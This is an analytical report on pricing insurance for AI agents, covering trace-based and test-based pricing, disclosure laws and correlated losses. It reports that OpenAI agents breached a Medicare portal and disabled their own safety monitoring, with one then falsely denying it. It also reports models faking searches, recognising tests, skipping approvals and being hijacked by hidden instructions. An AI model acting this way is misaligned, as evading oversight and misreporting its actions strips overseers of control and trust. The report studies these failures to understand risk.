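AIUC has a commercial interest in the result, since evidence that AI is becoming more reliable could persuade larger insurers to back its policies. But it published its method, its warnings and the one combination that showed the opposite result. The index is reasonable evidence that reported incidents have grown more slowly than usage, but it doesn't show how much an agent's failures cost.

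### What incident disclosure adds

Developers have begun to disclose some of their agents' failures. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In June, one of its agents breached an Australian Medicare data portal. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

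OpenAI described two more cases on 20 October. In both, agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one agent then falsely denied doing so. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the company had no satisfying explanation.

These accounts resemble the Cruise investigation more than Waymo's claims record. An underwriter can learn from them that an agent may get into systems it should not touch, or switch off the logs that the insurer relies on. But like crash reports without mileage, the 19 cases give no rate, and the developer chose which cases to publish. The delay in the Medicare case also matters to insurers, because an organisation cannot claim for a breach it does not know about. A year's claims record could look clean because nobody had told the victims.

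Two American states have passed laws requiring some AI developers to report certain safety incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and allows 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The New York law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

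Both laws target rare and severe events. SB 53 covers unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or loss of control of a model, if either leads to death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from one incident. Finally, it covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises such a risk.

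Most losses that an agent policy might cover would fall far below that threshold. The deletion of PocketOS's data would not qualify, nor would Cowbell's duplicate payments or incorrect tax returns. The Medicare breach probably would not either, since nobody is known to have been hurt. The agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring might qualify as deceptive, but only if the deception materially raised a catastrophic risk. The California duty also falls on the model's developer, so a bank or bookkeeper whose agent fails does not have to report the failure.

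American rules for automated vehicles require reports of much smaller events. A driverless taxi's operator, for example, must report a crash likely to have caused $1,000 of damage. California also exempts SB 53 reports from its public records law, so underwriters would see summaries at best. Governments may learn about dangerous models through the two laws, but the reports will not produce a loss record for ordinary agents.

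### The five conditions applied to agent insurance

| Condition | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Defined exposure unit | Not met | Insurers usually rely on revenue or company size, and have not agreed on a measure of agent activity |
| Baseline | Not met | Nobody has published a loss rate for people doing the same tasks, in the same unit |
| Enough comparable losses | Not met | No insurer appears to have published a count of claims paid under agent policies |
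| Known margin of error | Not met | AIUC tested its index by leaving out series, but could not measure the error from unreported incidents |
| Still holds after an update | Not shown | Harbor and AIUC repeat their tests, but neither has published evidence linking the results to losses |

For narrow tasks, performance guarantees are a partial exception to the first condition. Private claims files may contain more information than the public record, particularly at insurers that have paid for agents' mistakes under older policies.

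There is also no published loss ratio, which is the cost of claims divided by the premiums an insurer has earned. Trout and colleagues want American regulators to collect it for AI cover, along with the number of policies and the premiums, as they already do for cyber insurance. This would be a cheap improvement, but the ratio alone would not measure the risk of agents. If insurers earned $10 million in premiums and paid $2 million in claims, the ratio of 20% could mean that the agents were safe, that the policies were overpriced, or that exclusions left most losses uncovered. To tell which, regulators would also have to collect the number of tasks the agents performed and the claims insurers refused.

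## What experiments and models of agent pricing have found

Insurers have not published a claims count for AI agents, so researchers have looked for other ways to estimate what agents' mistakes will cost. The most detailed attempt, *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), prices individual tasks from agents' logs. It shows how such pricing could work, but it has no insurance claims data either, and its dollar amounts come from scenarios.

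### One customer, one task, one trace

This method insures each "episode", meaning one customer, one task and the trace the agent produces while doing it. Pricing each episode separately lets the insurer account for where the agent is working as well as which model it uses. The agent must also have a defined role that fixes the type of task and limits what it can access. "Match supplier invoices to orders and pay those under $5,000" would qualify, but "help with finance" would be too vague.

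Software first sorts each action in the trace into a class, such as reading, writing, sending a message, moving money or deleting. It then scores the action on five dimensions.

| Dimension | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Irreversibility | How hard the action is to undo: 0 for reading a file, 0.9 for a completed payment, 1 for a permanent deletion |
| Reach | How many files, services or outside parties the action affects |
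| Uncertainty | How likely the agent would be to act differently if it ran again |
| Timing | Where the action falls in the task |
| Attribution | How clearly the logs would show that the agent caused a loss |

An action's score is its irreversibility multiplied by a weighted sum of the other four. Reading a file has zero irreversibility, so it scores zero however many files the agent reads. Because fixed rules produce the scores, a customer can see why a task looks risky and dispute the score. Fixed rules also make mistakes easier to find. For example, the published algorithm scores later actions higher on timing, but the accompanying rubric gives earlier ones more weight.

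The score for the whole trace, R, is 60% of the average action score plus 40% of the average for the worst fifth of actions. A logistic curve then converts R into a probability of failure:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(3 − 6R))

Xu and colleagues work through an example in which a coding agent repairs a date parser and then updates a live database. Eight of the agent's ten actions only read files or run checks, and score zero. The parser edit scores 0.081. The database update scores 0.621 because it overwrites live records without a trial run. These scores give R = 0.29 and a failure probability of 22%. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453.

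The calculation uses only the worst action for the second part of R. The worst fifth of ten actions is two, and averaging both would lower the probability to 13% and the expected loss to about $3,800. An insurer could specify which method to use in the contract, but the difference shows how much the price depends on details nobody has yet tested against losses.

### From a probability to a price

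The last step applies the terms of the insurance policy:

L = p × v × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]

L is the expected claimable loss, p is the probability of a claim, and v is the attribution score for the trace. ρ is the coinsurance, the share of each loss that the policyholder keeps. S is the size of the loss, D is the deductible, C is the policy limit, and E means the average over possible loss sizes.

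Suppose an invoice agent has a claim probability of 0.002 per task and an attribution score of 0.9. A loss would cost $100,000, and the policy has a $10,000 deductible, a $50,000 limit and no coinsurance.

- Loss above the deductible: $100,000 − $10,000 = $90,000
- Most the policy will pay: $50,000
- Expected claimable loss: 0.002 × 0.9 × $50,000 = $90 a task

If the true probability is 0.01, the insurer's expected loss is $450 a task, and a $90 premium would cover a fifth of it. The expected loss also depends on how losses are spread. If half the losses were $10,000 and half were $190,000, the average would still be $100,000, but the policy would pay nothing on the smaller ones and the insurer's expected loss would fall to $45.

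By the rule of three, the insurer needs 1,500 independent tasks without a loss before it can say with 95% confidence that the probability of a loss is no higher than 0.002. The true probability could be anywhere below that, so any price from zero to $90 would be consistent with the record.

The default curve cannot produce a probability as low as 0.002, because even a trace with no risky actions (R = 0) gets 0.047. The curve may start that high because Xu and colleagues based their scenarios on the rates at which agents fail benchmark tasks, and most failed tasks never lead to a claim. If a coding agent can't fix a bug, for example, its owner usually just tries again. Xu and colleagues intend users to recalibrate the curve for each type of work, but an insurer would need claims data, or something close to it, to do that.

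### The pricing results

The main experiment used 25,000 simulated episodes. A flat price for every user of the same product differed from the expected loss by an average of $17,700 per episode, while the trace-based price differed by an average of $569.

Much of that improvement probably comes from knowing what type of task the agent does. The simulation draws four types equally often, and their assumed losses differ enormously.

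| Task | Failure probability | Average loss | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | 15% | $501,000 | $75,200 |
| Coding | 12% | $24,300 | $2,900 |
| Web and customer support | 10% | $13,400 | $1,300 |
| Documents | 7% | $4,100 | $300 |

The average expected loss is $19,900. An insurer that charged everyone that amount would overcharge document work by about $19,600 and undercharge financial work by about $55,000. It could remove most of that error without reading any traces, by asking customers what the agent was for. Xu and colleagues also found that a price based on customer and task did better than the flat price, but their headline figure compares trace pricing with the flat price.

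The simulator also builds in the link between traces and losses. For each episode, it draws a hidden probability of failure, then creates the action scores by adding a little random noise to that probability. The "true" price in the test is the same probability multiplied by the average loss for the task, so the scores already give the pricing method close approximations of the probability it needs. The experiment shows that the method can recover risk when traces reveal it, but doesn't establish that real traces do.

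A second simulation, by Xu and colleagues, tested whether better information would keep an insurer solvent. It compared an existing premium formula with one that adds a charge for the worst 5% of losses. Without that charge, premiums covered claims in at most 4.5% of the simulated periods. With the largest charge tested, this rose to 79.8%, but higher charges also led fewer customers to buy cover. At a lower charge, only 14.8% of customers bought cover and premiums were sufficient 23.8% of the time. The simulated insurer had no reserves or reinsurance, so a real one would fail less often. But even an insurer that knew the average loss exactly would need to charge for bad years.

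### Real traces with invented losses

Xu and colleagues also used traces from SWE-smith, a public collection of coding-agent runs. The traces came from real agent behaviour, but nobody had insured the tasks or recorded a financial loss from them.

The first test was whether the trace score could tell failed tasks from successful ones. The measure was AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed task has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On 5,000 runs, the trace model reached 0.637. A neural network trained on the sequence of tools reached 0.676, but its scores would be harder to explain to a customer or a claims adjuster.

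The trace score R alone had an AUC of only 0.548. Xu and colleagues describe the better model as the same five dimensions with a two-parameter calibration, but calibration cannot explain the difference, because a rising logistic curve changes the probabilities without changing their order, and the AUC depends only on the order. The better model must use some information in the trace that R leaves out, and an insurer would want to know what that information is.

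A score with a modest AUC can still be useful to an insurer, which needs the average prediction for each group of tasks to be right and can charge one group more without knowing which task will fail. But the AUC doesn't measure whether the price level is right, because doubling every predicted probability would double the expected losses and leave the AUC unchanged.

The score may not transfer between types of work either. In a small test on customer-service tasks, the score's relationship to failure could reverse, because some agents failed by doing too little. An agent whose trace shows no risky actions may have been careful, or a company rule may have stopped it from issuing a refund the customer was owed.

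The researchers then asked experts to check the economic labels on 300 traces, and the experts accepted 295 unchanged. The second expert saw labels that were already filled in, which may have raised the acceptance rate, since people tend to accept reasonable suggestions that they might not have made themselves. When the reviewers judged the reasoning behind each loss, they gave a full "yes" in 53.7% of cases and a partial yes in the rest. The audit supports the labels as plausible descriptions, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it does not confirm the dollar amounts.

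Finally, the paper tested whether the score could be used to decide when a human should step in. On 1,000 traces, intervening only when the expected saving exceeded the cost of review cut the average of the worst 5% of losses by 72%, to $3,069, and required intervention in 18.8% of episodes. A simple rule that stopped every deletion, database change or payment intervened in 25.7% of episodes and left that average higher, at $5,018.

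The comparison makes a reasonable case for choosing which actions to review by their likely cost instead of by the name of the tool. But the experiment used the same loss model to select tasks for review and to calculate how much the reviews saved, with an assumed success rate for the reviewers. No person stopped an agent during the experiment. A trial that randomly assigned live tasks to different review rules would show whether tired or hurried reviewers achieve the assumed success rate.

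### Why the agent needs a defined role

Xu and colleagues include a theorem about when trace pricing beats a flat price. In simplified form, the number of comparable episodes an insurer needs grows in proportion to

d / Δ²

where d is the number of features needed to describe a trace, and Δ is how much the trace improves the prediction of losses. The full formula also includes the largest possible loss and a bound on the size of the features.

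A defined role keeps d small. If the insurer records 20 features at each step and the task can last 50 steps, d is at most 1,000. For an agent with 200 features a step and 500 steps, d could be 100,000, and the insurer would need roughly a hundred times as many episodes. If the trace is half as informative, the number of episodes needed quadruples. An unrestricted agent has no agreed list of tools or maximum task length, so an insurer cannot fix d in advance.

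The theorem gives sufficient conditions for pricing to work, but does not prove that pricing must fail when they are not met. A few features might be enough to summarize a long trace well. Xu and colleagues concede that prediction may be possible for a general-purpose agent, but argue that neither the customer nor a claims adjuster could check which activities the price covered. This practical argument is more persuasive than the mathematics, which also assumes that episodes are drawn independently from the same distribution. A new model version breaks that assumption, even if the agent's role stays the same.

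An insurer normally sets a premium before the work starts, but the trace exists only afterwards. Xu and colleagues propose using old traces to set the initial price and updating it as the agent works. In the database example, the risk estimate rises nearly fivefold between the start of the task and the live update. A customer could stop the agent just before the higher-priced step and restart it at the lower rate, so Xu and colleagues recommend a clause that keeps the higher rate.

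With the default settings, insuring that database task would cost $12,324 and having an engineer review it would cost $80, so most businesses would choose the review. For tasks like this, the estimate may be more useful for deciding when to interrupt the agent than for selling insurance.

### Test scores in place of claims

Trout and colleagues propose a different substitute for claims. They would use test results as "quasi-actuarial data", because an agent's tools and model change too quickly for past losses to describe the current version, while an insurer can test that version right away.

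They assign different jobs to different tests. Performance evaluations run the system on the work it will actually do, to estimate how often it fails. Red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to break the system, indicates how bad a failure could be. For systems with several agents, testers can also corrupt one agent's output and see whether the others contain the error. The results go into a schematic formula:

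Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system factor × sector factor × accumulation loading) / (1 − profit margin)

The system factor lowers the premium for good safeguards, and the accumulation loading is an extra charge for losses that could affect many customers at once. Suppose testers run the invoice agent on 4,000 representative invoices, and it pays the wrong amount 12 times, at an average cost of $400 per error.

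- Failure probability: 12 / 4,000 = 0.003
- Expected loss: 0.003 × $400 = $1.20 an invoice
- For 100,000 invoices a year: $120,000
- With factors of 0.9 for safeguards, 1.2 for the sector and 1.1 for accumulation: $142,560
- With a 10% profit margin: $142,560 / 0.9 = $158,400

The count of 12 failures has a 95% confidence interval of about 6 to 21, so chance alone would allow expected losses between $62,000 and $210,000. The three factors are harder to defend because no claims data support them. The safeguards factor could also count the agent's safeguards twice, since the failure rate already reflects them if they were switched on during the test.

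Insurers in other fields have used inspections to set prices. Trout and colleagues cite nuclear insurers, whose premiums could differ by up to about 40% depending on engineering reports, and cyber insurers, who give discounts of up to 25% for good security. Whether insurers should trust tests of AI agents as much depends on how well the results predict what happens after release.

### Do tests predict behaviour after release?

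The best direct evidence comes from OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took real conversations with an older model, removed the older model's last reply and had the new model write a replacement. They counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies, such as deceiving the user about which tools the model had used. After the new model's release, they counted the same behaviours in real use. They used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

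Among types of forbidden content whose rate changed by at least half, the new method predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time. OpenAI's older test, which uses prompts that previously caused trouble, was right 54% of the time. Across all 20 categories, the new method was right in 84% of such cases.

A premium depends on the rate itself, which was harder to predict. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The worst concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations for one model, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. If each case had cost $1,000, an insurer relying on the forecast would have charged 1.7 cents a conversation to cover claims averaging 35 cents.

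Overall, the test scored no better than simply assuming that the new model would behave like the last one, though the simulation was closer in 11 of 20 categories. Rates changed by at least half in 11 categories, and the simulation was closer in 8 of those. The test may therefore help most when an update changes how a model behaves, which is also when an old claims record is least reliable. But an insurer will not know beforehand which updates will do this.

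The main forecasts covered chats with ordinary users and excluded enterprise accounts, coding agents and software that calls the model directly. Businesses would want to insure many of the excluded uses. Agent sessions are also harder to replay than chats because the test has to recreate the files, databases and websites the agent would have encountered. Letting an unreleased model use the live systems could cause the losses the insurer wants to predict.

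Williams and colleagues used a second model to imitate the responses of those systems, and tried this on about 120,000 runs by coding agents inside OpenAI. Another model, asked to pick the real run from a pair, initially chose the imitation only 11.6% of the time. When the imitating model had access to the original code, past tool responses and other records, that rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The replays can apparently look realistic to a model, but that is a weaker test than predicting how often agents damage something.

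Another obstacle for outsiders is that the conversations belong to the developer. When the researchers used a public collection of older chats instead, the average error grew from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. An insurer could therefore make a rough forecast for a chatbot without private data, but there is no comparable evidence yet for agents.

### Models that recognise a test

Anyone who relies on test results assumes that a system behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Williams and colleagues showed an OpenAI model records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test. The model labelled as tests 98.9% to 100% of the records from traditional tests, but only 5.38% of those from real use. Obvious clues, such as exam-style questions, explained many of its answers.

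A model that recognises a test may not act differently in it, but Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, report that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations, which check whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended. Motorists in the telematics research also drove more safely while their insurer was monitoring them. An insurer that relied on a one-off test could therefore underestimate the risk of an agent that behaves better in the test than in ordinary use.

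It matters whether the clue that gives away a test also appears in real use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) compared test scenarios with records of staff at Britain's AI Security Institute using a coding agent. If customers really do set tasks that look artificial, the agent may be just as suspicious in everyday use, and the test remains a fair guide. But the agent will meet a fake file system or an empty inbox only in the test. Replaying real work removes many such clues. In the OpenAI study, signs of test awareness in replayed chats stayed within 2.6 times their rate in real use, far closer than in traditional tests.

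### Which test should set the price?

An underwriter might prefer a published safety benchmark because it is free and covers many models. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. The three benchmarks that most models completed ranked the same 18 models differently.

The small model Llama-3.1-8B scored best of the 18 models on a benchmark that measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, but second to last on one that measures whether an agent obeys instructions hidden in the material it reads. An insurer would therefore give the model either the largest discount or nearly the highest price, depending on which benchmark the insurer used. The first score may partly reflect the model's limited ability, because an agent that isn't capable enough to finish a harmful task looks safer.

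On a third benchmark, a program that answered "unsafe" to every question would have outscored five models. Wang and colleagues also compared the benchmarks with success on customer-service tasks. After adjusting for general knowledge, they found no clear relationship, though with about 20 models they could have missed a moderate one. They did not compare the benchmarks with financial losses. The models are now old, but an insurer choosing a benchmark today would still need to know which kind of failure leads to claims.

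A passing score can also hide how an agent reached its result. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) warns that an agent may complete a task while bypassing a security policy or skipping a required confirmation. For example, an invoice agent that pays the right supplier without waiting for approval would pass a test of accuracy, but its trace would show the missing approval. Test scores and traces therefore work better together than separately.

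### Clean results and rare losses

Tests are least informative about the rare failures that may account for most of an insurer's costs. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) builds on the rule of three to calculate how much a test that finds no failures should change someone's mind.

Suppose an insurer is unsure whether the invoice agent's claim probability is 0.002 or 0.001, an expected loss of $90 or $45 a task. A task without a claim is slightly more likely if the lower figure is right, so each one slightly raises the odds in that figure's favor. By Kaur's formula, it takes about 2,300 such tasks to raise those odds tenfold. If both probabilities were a hundred times smaller, it would take about 230,000.

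Skilled attackers can learn more from fewer attempts if their attacks work much better on unsafe systems than on safe ones. If an attack succeeds 90% of the time against unsafe systems and 10% of the time against safe ones, a single failure multiplies the odds that the system is safe by nine. If the attack also succeeds 85% of the time against safe systems, a failure multiplies those odds by only 1.5. Kaur therefore objects to reporting attack success rates alone. An underwriter also needs to know how the same attack performs on systems already known to be safe or unsafe, and few such reference systems exist for agents.

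*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a way to estimate how likely each question in a small test is to produce an unwanted behaviour, then use the riskiest questions to project what will happen when users ask far more. This could give insurers an early estimate of risks too rare to count. The method assumes that future questions will resemble past ones, which may stop being true as soon as a customer gives an agent access to a new payment system. It also assumes that the pattern among the riskiest test questions holds for even riskier questions that weren't in the test.

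### Pricing what an agent is allowed to do

Zhu offers a framework that relies less on any single score. An underwriter would combine five kinds of evidence:

- an inventory of what the agent does, how many transactions it handles and what it can change
- the strength of controls such as approvals, logs and the ability to reverse an action
- a library of loss scenarios, including fraud, wrong advice and service outages
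- costs from similar claims in cyber, professional and product liability insurance
- a map of the model providers and other suppliers that customers share

The main rating factor would be the agent's permissions instead of the customer's revenue. Permissions are more practical than traces because the insurer knows them before the policy starts. They can also limit the size of a loss. If an agent can make up to 40 payments a day of up to $5,000 each, and someone checks the account every evening, it can mistakenly send at most $200,000 before each check.

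Zhu does not fit this qualitative framework to data or estimate how much permission to delete files should add to an agent's premium, so two careful underwriters could follow it and quote very different prices. Still, it gives insurers a sensible list of data to record, starting with the first policy. They could later use Xu and colleagues' method to test whether agents with the same permissions use them differently.

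### What paid claims would add

Controlled studies can compare two pricing rules under identical conditions and repeat a dangerous task without hurting anyone, but they cannot show how often a customer notices a mistake, whether a court blames the agent, or what the parties settle for. In Xu and colleagues' formula, these unknowns affect the claim probability, the attribution score and the size of the loss. Only data on paid and refused claims could show whether estimates of those three values are right. The same data could also show whether businesses supervise their agents less once insured.

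An insurer could start learning with a fairly small pilot. It would set each task's risk score before the outcome was known, keep the traces of uneventful tasks as well as failed ones, and label every claim by cause, as Zhu recommends.

Suppose the claim probability is 0.002 per task and the pilot covers 20,000 tasks, so the insurer expects 40 claims. If the half of tasks with higher risk scores has twice the claim rate of the other half, about 27 claims would come from the higher-scored half and 13 from the other. A split that uneven would arise by chance only about one time in 25, so the insurer would have fair evidence that tasks with higher scores are more likely to lead to claims.

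Setting the price would take much longer. At the same claim probability, an agent would have to complete about 541,000 tasks to produce the 1,082 claims needed for full credibility on frequency, and the developer would probably have updated the agent before then.

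## Where the two risks differ: theory and the record of cyber insurance

Most differences between automated vehicles and AI agents are differences of degree, which insurers could reduce by collecting more data or covering only narrow jobs. A difference of kind would leave insurers without something that motor pricing depends on, however much data they had. Attackers and shared faults come closest to being differences of kind, and cyber insurers have had to price both.

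### What to count and what to compare it with

A mile works well as an exposure unit partly because an operator cannot redefine it, but the owner of an AI agent can more easily change what counts as a task. Suppose an agent makes one costly mistake for every 10,000 invoices it pays. The loss rate is 1 in 10,000 if the owner counts each invoice as a task, but 1 in 100 if the owner counts each batch of 100 invoices as a task.

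Measuring risk by the hour has a different problem, because agents get faster. If the same agent pays 100 invoices an hour, it makes a mistake every 100 hours on average. If an update then halves its mistakes per invoice but makes it five times as fast, it will make a mistake every 40 hours, which is 2.5 times the hourly risk.

The risk per mile also varies. Waymo's reported crash rate per mile was more than three times as high in Austin as in Phoenix, and an insurer can handle such gaps by pricing each place separately. An insurer of AI agents could likewise choose a unit for each type of work, such as an invoice paid or a support request closed, so an agent with one narrow job differs from a vehicle only in degree. But even with more data, no single unit would track the expected loss for a general assistant that both books flights and edits databases.

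A human baseline is also easier to find for some kinds of work than others. Waymo's came from motor insurance claims against human drivers. Trout and colleagues think insurers' decades of claims for professional negligence and similar risks could supply usable baselines for agents. But insurers usually record those claims relative to a firm's revenue or headcount, and coworkers correct most office mistakes before anyone makes a claim. It would be more informative to give bookkeepers and an agent the same sample of invoices and count the errors that would have cost money. That test would not help with work that nobody did before, such as rereading in one night every contract a company has ever signed.

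### Open-ended work and unnoticed errors

A driverless taxi operates only in an area that its operator has chosen and, in many places, a regulator has approved. An agent's permissions limit it in a similar way. Ordinary business software has a fixed purpose, whereas agents accept open-ended instructions and, as Trout and colleagues point out, remain general-purpose even when developers try to restrict them. The owner can still withhold tools and access, so this is a difference of degree, and Xu and colleagues' theorem on defined roles depends on owners doing so. But businesses pay for agents because they are flexible, and an agent that could only read invoices when its insurance policy began may be able to pay them six months later.

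A collision is hard to miss, but an AI agent's mistakes can go unnoticed, which makes the agent's early claims record look too good. Suppose an agent makes 40 costly errors in a year. Customers notice 10 of them by December and 15 more the next year, and never notice the rest. An insurer that sets the next year's price in December will know about only a quarter of the errors.

Motor insurers also receive late claims, and they scale up recent figures using the delays they saw in earlier years. Insurers of a new type of agent have no earlier years to use, but they could pay reviewers to check a random sample of finished tasks, including those that seemed to go well. Trout and colleagues also note that fast-changing technology has an advantage, because developers rebuild much of it every few months and a hidden fault has less time to do damage than a toxic product that stays on sale for decades.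 Errors that the agent has already made, such as incorrect tax returns, would remain after a rebuild.

### Money, injuries and attackers

The number of people in and around a car limits how many it can injure in one crash, whereas financial losses depend more on whose money is at stake. In NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025), which covers incidents from 2020 to 2024, 0.7% of claims from businesses with revenue below $2 billion reached $5 million, compared with 24% of claims from larger companies. These were cyber claims, and only 235 came from the larger companies, but the gap is too wide to be chance. Even an insurer that knew exactly how often an agent fails would know little about its expected loss without knowing who the customer is.

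Xu and colleagues note that AI providers often disclaim consequential damages (indirect losses such as missed sales). Unlike a pedestrian hit by a car, a business customer may have agreed by contract to bear much of the cost of an agent's mistake, in which case the loss never appears in the provider's liability claims. A low claims rate is therefore weaker evidence of safety for an agent than for a taxi.

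Deliberate attack is harder to treat as a matter of degree. If a criminal finds a hidden instruction that makes one company's agent send him money, he will try it on every similar agent he can reach, whereas heavy rain does not become more frequent because a car handles it badly. The frequency of losses then depends on how profitable the attack is, and claims from before its discovery are little help in predicting losses in the months after. Trout and colleagues expect that insurers will always struggle to price criminal misuse.

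Motor insurers have long dealt with theft and staged crashes, and someone could attack an automated taxi fleet through its software. But an AI agent that reads emails and websites is more exposed to attack because it constantly takes in text from strangers.

### How long a loss record stays valid

Vehicle software changes too, and Waymo's published claims rates are averages over several versions. Agents change faster, both in what they do and in how well they do it. Trout and colleagues report that the length of task an agent can finish without help has been doubling about every four months. At that rate, an agent that could handle one-hour jobs a year ago can handle eight-hour jobs now, with more at stake in each.

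The effect on pricing depends on how much of the record still applies. Suppose an insurer receives 100 claims a year for one type of agent. If claims stay relevant for five years, it can use 500 of them, for a credibility of 0.68. If they stay relevant for only four months, it never has more than about 33 usable claims, and its credibility stays at 0.18 however long it has been in business. A larger volume of claims can make up for this, since an insurer with 3,250 a year would reach full credibility every four months. Some agents may eventually do enough work to produce that many.

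A claims record can also become outdated when the insured changes nothing. *Cyber claims frequency falls 29% in US, Canada in 2025* (Lerner, 2026) reports that the broker Marsh received 29% fewer notices of cyber claims from its US and Canadian clients in 2025 than in 2024. Claims Journal's *AI Advances Coincide With Sharp Rise in Cyber Incidents, Marsh Data Shows* (2026) then reported that Marsh's clients had notified it of 48 incidents in the last two weeks of May and 105 in the last two weeks of October. Meredith Schnur of Marsh thought that attackers' use of AI had contributed to a significant number of the incidents.

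Two fortnights are a small sample, and one hacking campaign can hit many clients at once. But an insurer that used the 2025 figures to price a year's cover in January would have relied on a fall that then reversed. By contrast, the human drivers in Waymo's baseline are unlikely to become twice as dangerous in five months.

### One fault and a thousand claims

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 agents for a year, and each has a 1% chance of causing a $100,000 loss. The expected loss is 1,000 × 0.01 × $100,000 = $1 million, whether the agents fail separately or all together. The standard deviation, which measures how far a typical year strays from that average, is very different:

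- **Independent losses:** $100,000 × √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ $0.31 million
- **One shared fault that hits every agent:** $100 million × √(0.01 × 0.99) ≈ $9.95 million

In the first case, the insurer has about ten losses in most years. In the second, it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $100 million in the remaining year.

An insurer needs capital, money beyond the expected loss, to survive a bad year. The table assumes that the insurer must be able to pay all claims in 199 years out of 200, and that investors want 8% a year on the capital. The middle column divides the agents equally among three model providers whose faults are independent. The premium excludes expenses.

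| | Independent losses | Three providers | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Standard deviation | $0.31 million | $5.7 million | $9.95 million |
| Chance of a year without claims | Almost zero | 97% | 99% |
| Money needed for claims | $1.9 million | $33 million | $100 million |
| Premium per agent | $1,070 | $3,590 | $8,920 |

Each agent has the same chance of failing in all three columns, yet the premium in the last column is more than eight times that in the first. Most of the $8,920 premium pays for capital, so anyone who took it as a measure of the agent's own failure rate would overestimate that rate about ninefold.

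The shared fault also makes the claims record almost useless. If 1,000 independent agents went a year without a loss, the rule of three would put the annual failure rate below 0.3%. If one fault would affect them all, that year counts as a single trial, and the insurer would need about 300 years without a loss to show that the rate was below 1%.

Selling more policies does not solve the problem. Xu and colleagues show that when a shared fault has probability q, the variance of the average loss per policy settles at

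q(1 − q) × (average loss with the fault − average loss without it)²

as the number of policies grows. Here that is 0.01 × 0.99 × $100,000², which gives a standard deviation of $9,950 per agent whether the insurer covers a thousand agents or a million. Independent losses would average out towards zero.

Even if the shared fault accounted for only a tenth of each agent's 1% chance of failure, the standard deviation would be about $3.1 million, ten times the figure for independent failures.

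The example may also understate the cost of a bad year, because it assumes that each loss costs $100,000 no matter how many firms suffer one at the same time. Satter (2026) reports in *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* that the Israeli security company Sygnia reached its limit on 29 October, when another client reported a breach. A firm that has to wait for specialists will probably lose more.

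### What limits a taxi fleet's worst day

Waymo's cars all use the same driving software, so they share faults too. In the first half of 2026 the fleet drove about 550,000 miles a day. At Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, that means roughly one injury crash every three days. If a bad update made such crashes a hundred times as likely, the fleet would have about 37 on the first day. Assuming each crash cost $1 million, the total would be $37 million, which private insurers could pay.

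The crashes might not continue into a second day, because people would notice dozens of them within hours and Waymo or a regulator could stop the fleet, as both have stopped its freeway rides. Most software faults also need a trigger, such as an unusual road closure, and the cars would meet it at different times. The main exception is an attacker who takes control of the fleet and makes many cars crash at once.

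An agent fault can reach thousands of firms in the same minute and go unnoticed for weeks. Developers can copy some of the fleet's protections, for instance by giving an update to 1% of customers first. In the example of 1,000 agents, that would cut the worst loss from $100 million to $1 million, provided someone noticed the fault before the wider release. Agents therefore differ from a taxi fleet only in degree when faults are obvious, but if a fault were silent, neither the developer nor the insurer would know when the release should stop.

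### How many agents depend on the same models

Trout and colleagues estimate that more than 80% of deployments depend on three model providers: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Three cloud companies supply about 60% of the computing, storage and networking that agents run on.

Market share overstates how closely failures are linked. Each provider offers several families of models with different weaknesses, and most application developers keep a backup model from another provider. But a backup helps mainly when a model stops working. If the model keeps running but behaves badly, nothing prompts a switch. And when an application does switch, the insurer is covering a model it may never have assessed.

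In 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model to be more agreeable, then withdrew the update a week later because many users found it sycophantic. Every business using that version would have received the change at about the same time. A flaw that could leak customer data likewise affected all agents built with Salesforce's Agentforce. According to Trout and colleagues, security researchers found most of the documented flaws in such tools before anyone exploited them on a large scale. There is therefore strong evidence of concentration, but the evidence for large shared losses still consists mostly of near misses.

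A recent outage shows how uncertain the size of such a loss can be. From 12 to 14 November 2026, a failure of Microsoft 365 disrupted businesses around the world. Owens (2026), in *Microsoft email, teams goes out globally*, reported that users had lost access to Outlook, Teams and the AI assistant Copilot. The estimates of insured losses varied widely:

- The risk modeller CyberCube thought they would most likely be below $100 million, with an upper bound of $350 million, according to Actuarial Post's *Less than $100m estimated losses from Microsoft outage*.
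- Howard (2026), in *Insurance Loss Estimates for Microsoft Outage Range From $100M to $700M*, collected higher figures from other industry observers.
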